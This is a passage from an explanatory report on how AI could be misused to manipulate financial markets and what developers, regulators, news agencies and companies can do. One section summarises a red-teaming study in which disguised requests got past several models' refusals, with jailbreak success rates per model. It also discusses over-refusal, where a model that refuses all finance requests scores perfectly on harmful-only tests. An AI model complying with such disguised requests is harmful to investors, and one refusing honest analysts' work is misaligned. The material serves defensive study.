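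When Hou and colleagues made the requests plainly, the five general-purpose models they tested almost never complied. XuanYuan, a model specialised in finance, complied more often. But the researchers had kept only the requests that Qwen2.5, one of the five, consistently refused. That removed borderline requests like the analyst's memo, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle such requests. The test also didn't measure how often the models would refuse honest work.

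The researchers then disguised the requests using three automated methods. They counted a disguise as successful only when another model judged the answer to be a complete violation. The table shows the average success rate across the three methods.

| Model | Crimes, English | Crimes, Chinese | Ethical violations, English | Ethical violations, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 32% | 53% | 41% | 43% |
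| XuanYuan (13 billion) | 57% | 70% | 45% | 49% |
| InternLM3 (8 billion) | 72% | 65% | 49% | 47% |
| GLM-4 (9 billion) | 72% | 87% | 57% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 66% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 94% | 91% | 79% | 71% |

The larger models weren't safer. Llama 3, one of the two smallest, resisted best, and a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did slightly worse than the one in the table. Language affected the results, but not in a consistent direction.

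These are all small models by current standards. Hou and colleagues also tried one of the methods on two stronger models, using 25 requests from each category. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 89% of the requests about crimes and GPT-5.1 on 35%. GPT-5.1 did worse on ethical violations, failing on 50 of 75 requests (67%). One of the three ethical categories, a lack of independence and objectivity, is the closest match to a one-sided memo. Such requests may be harder to recognise because they resemble ordinary office work. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.1, so these figures don't describe its current products.

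Adding a safety reminder to a model's instructions helped unevenly. In Chinese, a reminder written for finance cut the failure rate under one method from 82% to 48% for Qwen2.5 and from 90% to 72% for GLM-4. One of the other methods still worked with every reminder.

Other tests of financial misuse contain little about market manipulation. *FinTrust* (2025) has 1,000 requests about ten illegal activities, including insider trading, but no category for manipulation. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) has 989 requests, of which 29 concern market manipulation and 31 concern misinformation based on rumours. So few requests give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. If a model failed on 10 of the 29 manipulation requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 53%.

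A better test would pair each dishonest request with an honest request for the same memo, then count how often the model complies with the dishonest ones and refuses the honest ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, but it would be useless to an analyst.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that scores a request or a draft answer for signs of forbidden use. If the score is high, the service can block the answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer. The classifier may catch a disguised request that the main model misses, and developers can update the classifier without retraining the model.

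In the example, a classifier could flag a request for many invented authors, or an answer that looks like a press release in the company's name. If the analyst and the fabricator send identical text, the classifier can't tell them apart because it gives both the same score, and making it stricter would block both.

Honest users lose time when a classifier blocks them by mistake. Anthropic says a block doesn't by itself mean someone has broken the rules. It lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards, but the two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar programme for finance could verify licensed analysts. It would also need to be open to independent researchers, who often investigate small companies, or it would favour large firms over them.

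### Monitoring a whole account

Monitoring an account over time gives the developer evidence that a single request lacks. Suppose that one in 200 people who ask for a negative note is dishonest, and that dishonest users are 1,000 times as likely as honest ones to ask for 300 versions under different names. Someone who makes that request is then 83% likely to be dishonest. The developer's estimate stays at 0.5% for the fabricator, who asks for one ordinary note.

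Even at 83% precision, about one in six of the people flagged would be innocent. One might be a researcher who needs fake posts to train detection software. A person should therefore review flagged cases before the developer closes an account.

OpenAI's monitoring has found networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to defraud people, according to the company's threat report *Scam operations* (2025). One network wrote detailed biographies for fake investment experts and then asked ChatGPT for messages in their voices. Another ran WhatsApp groups in which about half a dozen accounts discussed investing, one posing as an expert and the rest as investors. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so OpenAI could see that one user was behind what looked to group members like several people talking.

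The report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. That is encouraging, but a scammer can use ChatGPT once to write a message and then send it to thousands of people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers another Cambodian network, which used fake investment experts and forged confirmations of share purchases. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, and some of the scammers' conversations mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, so its own monitoring may not have found the network unaided.

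These operations stole people's deposits and did not try to move a share price, but they show that developers can detect invented experts and artificial crowds, both of which someone running a pump-and-dump might use.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a closer parallel to a narrative campaign. OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that produced batches of short comments for fake social media profiles. One user called the profiles a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Most of the posts got little or no attention.

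Related profiles on X falsely claimed that hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those claims, but linked the profiles to the campaign through their behaviour on X. A developer that looked only at its own service would have missed them. OpenAI compares the episode to earlier campaigns against rare-earth companies, including Lynas Rare Earths in 2022. Those campaigns were apparently meant to damage China's competitors rather than to profit from their share prices.

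Influence operations that use AI don't always get low engagement. Anthropic found that a commercial operation using Claude had engaged with tens of thousands of real social media accounts. OpenAI warns in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that people running such operations may use different companies' models for different parts of the work, so each developer sees only some of it.

Honest users lose some privacy when developers monitor conversations. Someone who read an analyst's unpublished note could trade ahead of it, so developers that let staff review such conversations need to restrict who can see them and stop those people from trading on what they read.

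### Agents that post and trade

An agent that can both publish and trade could carry out a whole pump-and-dump. A developer could require a person to approve any post about an asset that the agent holds or has recently traded. An analyst publishing one post would spend a few minutes checking it, while someone running a pump-and-dump with 300 posts would have to approve each one and could no longer claim that the agent had acted alone.

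Current policies focus more on trading than on this combination. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to "automate actions like stock trading or other investment transactions". OpenAI's general policy now bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including financial activities, without human review. Brokers such as Robinhood let agents trade without approval for each order, which seems to conflict with that policy unless small trades don't count as high-stakes or setting the agent's instructions counts as review.

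Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is more permissive about trading. It bans unauthorised, illegal or fraudulent financial transactions, which leaves room for lawful ones. It also bans using agents to run multiple accounts to evade detection or to automate "coordinated inauthentic behavior".

A developer can enforce such limits only on tools connected to its own service. If one company's agent writes the posts and another's places the trades, neither developer sees both. A broker that connects to outside agents sees the orders but may not see the posts.

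### Working with regulators

Developers and regulators hold different parts of the evidence. A regulator can see who sold shares before a false story appeared, but may need the developer's records to find out who drafted it. If the regulator has a suspicious article and a legal right to those records, the developer could search its model's past answers for matching text. The search could expose someone who fabricated a story, or clear an analyst whose conversation shows her working through the company's accounts.

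This works only if the developer still has the conversation, and keeping conversations for longer puts every user's privacy at greater risk. A request for records about one published article would expose fewer people than a rule requiring developers to report all suspicious financial writing. Such a rule would also overwhelm regulators with reports about honest analysts.

Cooperation is mostly voluntary. OpenAI shared information about the Cambodian networks with other companies and the authorities. But the only reports to authorities that Anthropic and OpenAI commit to in their usage policies concern the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. American brokers, by contrast, must report suspicious transactions.

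### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test new models for severe risks. OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and models acting autonomously.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle it through measures such as guidelines for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, objects strongly to dropping persuasion entirely.

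Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite that September, adding harmful manipulation to its framework. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the abilities xAI assesses.

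OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework includes harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks. It sets capability levels for the other three but not for manipulation, where it relies mainly on monitoring after release. OpenAI also describes its approach as exploratory, so the two companies are now closer than their decisions in 2025 suggest.

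Neither framework fits the memo well. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people who interact with a model, while investors would only read the finished memo. OpenAI's definition focuses on elections and public opinion, and its examples of severe harm involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The forged Emulex press release cost investors about $110 million. A scheme can therefore ruin thousands of investors and still be too small for a framework meant for catastrophes.

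Research for these frameworks can still be useful. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either talked to the model, which argued for one fund, or read cards that favoured one. The conversations changed more people's minds than the cards did and made participants more likely to stake a small bonus on their choice.

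Instructing the model to use manipulative tactics made it better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing them. Part of the conversations' advantage over the cards may have come from the extra time and attention they required. King (2026) also cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that results from a controlled experiment may not predict what happens elsewhere.

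A classifier that searches for manipulative language could miss calm, persuasive and false text, which is how a fabricated analyst's note would probably read. In the study's conversations about public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. But Akbulut and colleagues found that using such tactics more often didn't consistently make the model more persuasive.

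### What open-weight models leave out

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run it beyond the developer's control. Google DeepMind notes that access to the weights may let someone remove safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. But many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own safeguards.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Open-weight model run privately |
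|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Developer can close the account | Host can close the account | Licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Trained refusals | Present | Usually present | User can remove them |
| Classifiers | Developer can run them | Host can run them | Only if the user wants them |
| Account monitoring | Developer can do it | Host can do it | None |
| Limits on agents | Developer or broker can set them | Host or broker can set them | Only the broker can set them |
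| Records for investigators | Developer may have them | Host may have them | Only on the user's equipment |

The loss matters because even a model small enough to run on a laptop can write passable news, as the experiment by Loth and colleagues suggests. According to OpenAI, the Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models that operators run themselves.

Private use also has honest purposes. An analyst with confidential documents may prefer a model that sends nothing to another company. Withholding the weights of future models would take that option away from her. It would not stop the fabricator, because models that can write a convincing two-page note are already public and nobody can recall them.

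Safeguards on commercial services are still worthwhile because many offenders use whatever is convenient. Christopher Woolcott used ChatGPT for his forged takeover bid, and the Cambodian networks used it even for routine office work. Someone careful enough to run a private model will probably get past any developer's safeguards, but will still need somewhere to publish the story and a broker to place the trades.

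## What can exchanges, news services, platforms and companies do?

They can stop many forged announcements by checking who issued them, which is usually quicker and more reliable than working out whether the content is true or AI-written. In 2016 the news agency Bloomberg published headlines from a forged press release 64 seconds after receiving it, although a look at the supposed issuer's website would have given reason for suspicion. Checking the issuer helps less against rumours and accusations, which aren't presented as coming from the company.

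A forged announcement usually passes through several organisations before it moves a price. A filing system or press-release service issues it, a news agency turns it into a headline, social media accounts repeat it, and an exchange handles the trades. Any of them could stop it or slow it down.

### Checking the issuer

American companies publish official announcements through EDGAR, the SEC's filing system. Until September 2025 a company's staff and lawyers could share one set of access codes. Now each person who files needs the company's authorisation and their own login with a second proof of identity.

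This makes it harder to file in another company's name, but EDGAR publishes most filings before anyone at the SEC reads them. In 2015 someone used a valid EDGAR account, registered to an invented investment firm, to announce a bid for the cosmetics company Avon at nearly three times the market price. Avon's shares rose by as much as 20%.

Press-release services typically check new customers and confirm unusual releases by phone. Mark Jakob had an advantage when he sent the forged Emulex release to Internet Wire, because he had worked at Internet Wire. The safest check is to call a number already on file, since a forger can put an accomplice's number in the release. But even a perfect identity check would not have stopped Jonathan Larmore's fake bid for WeWork, because he issued that release himself.

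Companies listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange must normally warn the exchange at least ten minutes before publishing important news during trading hours, so a dramatic announcement without a warning is suspicious. If exchanges told news agencies on request whether a company had given notice, an agency could check a release without having to reach a spokesman.

### Signed records

A signed provenance record lets software check which company issued an announcement. The company's computer first reduces the announcement to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single letter. It then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted organisation confirms which company owns that key. A news agency's computers could run these checks in milliseconds.

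The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes the best-known standard for recording where content came from. The standard can also record edits, and people mainly use it for pictures, audio and video.

Digital signatures would have helped when the SEC's X account was hijacked, because the hijackers could not have signed the false bitcoin post without stealing the key. But readers can treat an unsigned announcement as suspicious only if the company signs all its genuine ones. Text also loses its signature when someone copies it into a post. Signatures don't prevent a company from lying about its own finances, because they show only who issued a claim.

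### The Vinci hoax

On November 22, 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office received an email that looked like a press release from Vinci, a large French construction company. It said that an audit had found accounting irregularities, that Vinci had actually made a loss, and that it had fired its finance chief. The times below come from a ruling by France's highest civil court, *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), and from Free Malaysia Today's *French hoax costs Bloomberg €5 mil in fines* (2019).

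| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | The forged release arrives |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes its first headline |
| 16:14:07 | Bloomberg begins deleting and correcting the headlines |
| About 16:35 | The hoaxers send out a fake denial |
| 17:02 | Vinci publishes a real denial on its website |

Vinci's shares fell by 18.28%, briefly cutting the company's market value by €6 billion. Investors who sold after the headlines lost €6.5 million, about 0.1% of that amount.

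The journalists told investigators they had checked the release's date, place and general appearance before publishing. They had not read all 590 words, which would take most people more than two minutes, and they could not see the sender's address. The release used legal phrases typical of English, although Vinci wrote to Bloomberg only in French. Its web address was slightly wrong, and so was the spokesman's phone number. Software that confirms an email came from the domain it names wouldn't catch a look-alike domain, so a news agency also needs a list of the addresses companies really use.

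France's markets regulator, the AMF, fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019 for spreading information it should have known was false. In September 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal cut the fine to €3 million because Bloomberg had corrected itself within minutes, which helped the affected shares recover. The highest court upheld the lower fine in February 2024.

The ruling sets out what a news service must do under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. Journalists can be liable for spreading a false story only if they did not follow their profession's rules, but this holds even if they made no money and meant no harm. They should check more serious claims more thoroughly, and urgency does not excuse skipping the checks. The court relied partly on Bloomberg's own guide, which tells journalists to begin by verifying that a release is authentic.

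Bloomberg said it was the victim of a sophisticated hoax, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Bloomberg v. AMF* (2021) opposed the AMF's fine as a threat to free expression. Nobody has identified the hoaxers, so the only known penalty fell on a company they had deceived. A news agency that waits for confirmation might also delay true news.

Traders pay for speed, so a news agency that spends three minutes checking a story loses business to one that doesn't. A general duty to check would help by removing the advantage of skipping this step. The duty would be harder to enforce against anonymous accounts that copy headlines, such as the one that spread the false tariff story in 2025. American law would also rarely hold an agency liable for mere carelessness.

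### Why marking AI text helps less

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, the software secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each word and favours one half. Human writing uses favoured words about half the time. If a model uses them 70% of the time, a 200-word text contains about 140 of them instead of 100. Chance typically shifts the count by only √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7, so someone who knows the pattern can be almost certain that the model wrote the text.

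Rewriting the text can destroy this evidence. If 110 favoured words remain, the excess is only 1.4 times the typical variation, which is common in human writing. Short posts are hard to identify even when they haven't been rewritten. A 40-word post with the same watermark would have about 28 favoured words instead of the 20 expected without one, and roughly one human-written post in 100 would score that high by chance. People who run open-weight models themselves can also leave the watermark out.

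Detectors that rely on writing style rather than a watermark miss some AI-written texts and wrongly flag some human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Some newer detectors are much better, but even a perfect one would be of little use to traders, because honest companies also draft announcements with AI.

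Suppose one press release in 1,000 is forged, and AI wrote 60% of the forged releases and 40% of the genuine ones. Learning that AI wrote a release would raise the chance that it was forged from 0.1% to 0.15%. Suppose also that 90% of forged releases fail an issuer check, and 1% of genuine ones fail it by mistake. A failed check alone would raise the chance from 0.1% to about 8%, which is enough to justify a phone call.

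### Labelling laws in the EU and China

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. They require companies that provide AI systems to add marks that software can read to AI-generated content. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

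The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June, explains how to mark content. It generally requires several layers of marking, because no single technique is good enough (Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*). But the law firm PLMJ notes that the code accepts a single mark for free-form text, which can't carry metadata (descriptive information stored inside a file). Such text therefore gets the least protection, even though it is the easiest content for forgers to produce.

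People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label realistic fake images, audio and video, as well as AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to European Commission guidelines (2026), this text can include investor information on a listed company's website. Text is exempt if someone takes public responsibility for publishing it and a person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, rather than just its spelling.

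The exemption may do more good than the label among honest publishers, because it rewards them for checking facts and naming someone accountable, but forgers will ignore both the exemption and the label. The guidelines also treat text sent to a small, closed chat group as unpublished, so organisers would not have to label it in some of the groups where they promote shares.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on September 1, 2025, requires visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and tell readers whether a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made (because its author declared it), or suspected of being AI-made. Users must declare AI content they post, and no one may maliciously remove a label.

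A user can still get text without a visible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it. The AI company must then keep a record for at least six months. The record could help investigators, but they would need to request it early, since cases like Sun Zheyuan's can take years.

Enforcement has intensified this year, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts in a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign also covers violent content, impersonation and harm to children, so those totals are weak evidence of action against market rumours. The labelling rules were already in force when the woman surnamed Wang posted her AI-written article about invented stock market rules in May 2026.

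### Software that looks for false claims

Other software tries to judge whether a financial claim is false, whoever wrote it. In *MFMDQwen*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this in English, Chinese, Bengali and Greek, and tested it on 2,432 items from nine datasets.

MFMDQwen's accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 95.4% across tests. Its best score came on a test using paragraphs of real financial news, some of which GPT-4.1 had altered by changing numbers, reversing the direction of events, exaggerating the mood or distorting causes. Two much larger models without the special training scored 53% and 55% on this test. MFMDQwen may have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's alterations, which wouldn't help it detect a forgery written from scratch.

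MFMDQwen's lowest score was on comparing claims with company reports, which is closest to what a careful analyst does. It got 70% of these right, compared with 75% for the same model before the extra training. On four smaller sets of 29 claims each, it got 25 or 26 right, but answering "false" every time would have got about 24 right. Comparisons with other models are also uncertain, because eight of the ten have identical scores on two unrelated datasets, which looks like a copying error.

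Even a much more accurate detector would work poorly on a busy news feed, because false stories are rare. Suppose a feed carries 50,000 items a day, five of them false, and the detector catches four of the five. The table shows the results if a person spends five minutes checking each flagged item.

| Genuine items wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Flagged items that are really false | Daily checking time |
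|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 2,300 | 0.2% | 192 hours |
| 1% | 500 | 0.8% | 42 hours |
| 0.1% | 50 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 5 | 44% | 45 minutes |

The first row uses MFMDQwen's lowest overall error rate as an example. An agency with that detector would need 24 people working eight-hour shifts to find four false stories. It could do much better by using the detector only on items that might move a price and whose issuer it couldn't confirm. With 200 such items a day, a 1% error rate would produce two false alarms. The agency could briefly hold back flagged items, so a false alarm would delay a true story by minutes rather than suppress it.

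### What platforms can remove or require

Social media platforms usually have less time to catch a false claim than a news agency does. The false tariff headline spread from a tiny account to a very large one in about two minutes. A moderator would rarely catch such a post in time, but if a post makes an unsourced claim about a takeover or resignation, the platform could wait before recommending it to people who don't follow the author.

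Platforms can make impersonation harder. A badge that confirms a company's identity should look different from one that anybody can buy, like the badge on an account that spread the false Pentagon picture. They can also see which accounts share devices or internet connections, which helps them find one person posing as many investors.

Removal is riskier when the platform has to judge criticism. China Daily reports that some of the accounts Chinese regulators penalised in December 2025 had invented policies on new share listings, but others had "maliciously aggregated" negative information about listed companies. An honest short seller's memo also gathers negative information, so a platform that removed such posts whenever a company complained would protect overpriced companies from criticism.

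The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial and to show that declaration to readers. In the UK, promoting investments in the course of business is generally a crime unless an authorised firm has approved the promotion, and some platforms accept financial advertisements only from firms they have checked. These rules mostly cover paid or professional promotion, so they can miss someone who owns the shares and doesn't say so. Platforms could also ask users to disclose shares they own in the companies they write about, as Seeking Alpha asks its authors to do.

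People can lie on a disclosure form, as many writers of paid articles did. The platform can't see their trades, but a false declaration gives investigators clear evidence of deceit.

### The first hour at a targeted company

A company has to find out whether a story is false before denying it, because a false denial can be fraud. In Basic v. Levinson, shareholders sued because a company had denied merger talks that were taking place. If only part of a story is false, the company should deny only that part.

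A company needs someone reachable who has the authority to speak for it. The forged Emulex release came out at 6:30 a.m. in California, where the company was based, and the headline that sank the shares appeared 43 minutes later. An employee on call, with an alert set for the company's name, could have used that time to deny the release.

The next calls should go to the exchange and the news agencies. An exchange can halt trading while it waits for the company's answer, even if the price hasn't moved enough to trigger a circuit breaker. The company can then publish a short denial on its website and as an official filing, and link to it from social media. An email isn't enough, as the fake denial in the Vinci hoax showed. Before the hour is over, staff should save copies of the false story and tell the regulator when it appeared, so investigators can look for suspicious trades.

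Most of these measures depend on preparation. The SEC had switched off two-step login on its X account months before the account was hijacked. Beall and colleagues recommend rehearsing for an attack and deciding in advance who speaks for the company. *Short of Human*, from the law firm McDermott, advises monitoring for AI-generated content, but a company should look for false claims whether a person or an AI wrote them.

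Sometimes another organisation can deny the story with more authority. Reuters reported in 2025 that China's securities regulator planned to become more active in dispelling market rumours. That would help with a false story about stamp duty, because the government knows whether it is true. Neither a regulator nor the company can refute an accusation of hidden fraud within an hour, as Farmland Partners found, but the company can say when it will publish evidence, such as bank confirmations or an outside audit.

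Some evidence suggests that quick corrections shorten a price move. The French courts found that Bloomberg's corrections, which began 48 minutes before Vinci's own denial, helped the shares recover substantially, though not completely. Emulex and the tariff headline fit the same pattern. But the stories corrected fastest were also the easiest to disprove, so we can't tell from these cases how much speed mattered by itself. Researchers could test this more fairly by comparing similar forgeries that companies denied after ten minutes and after an hour, if they could find enough of them.
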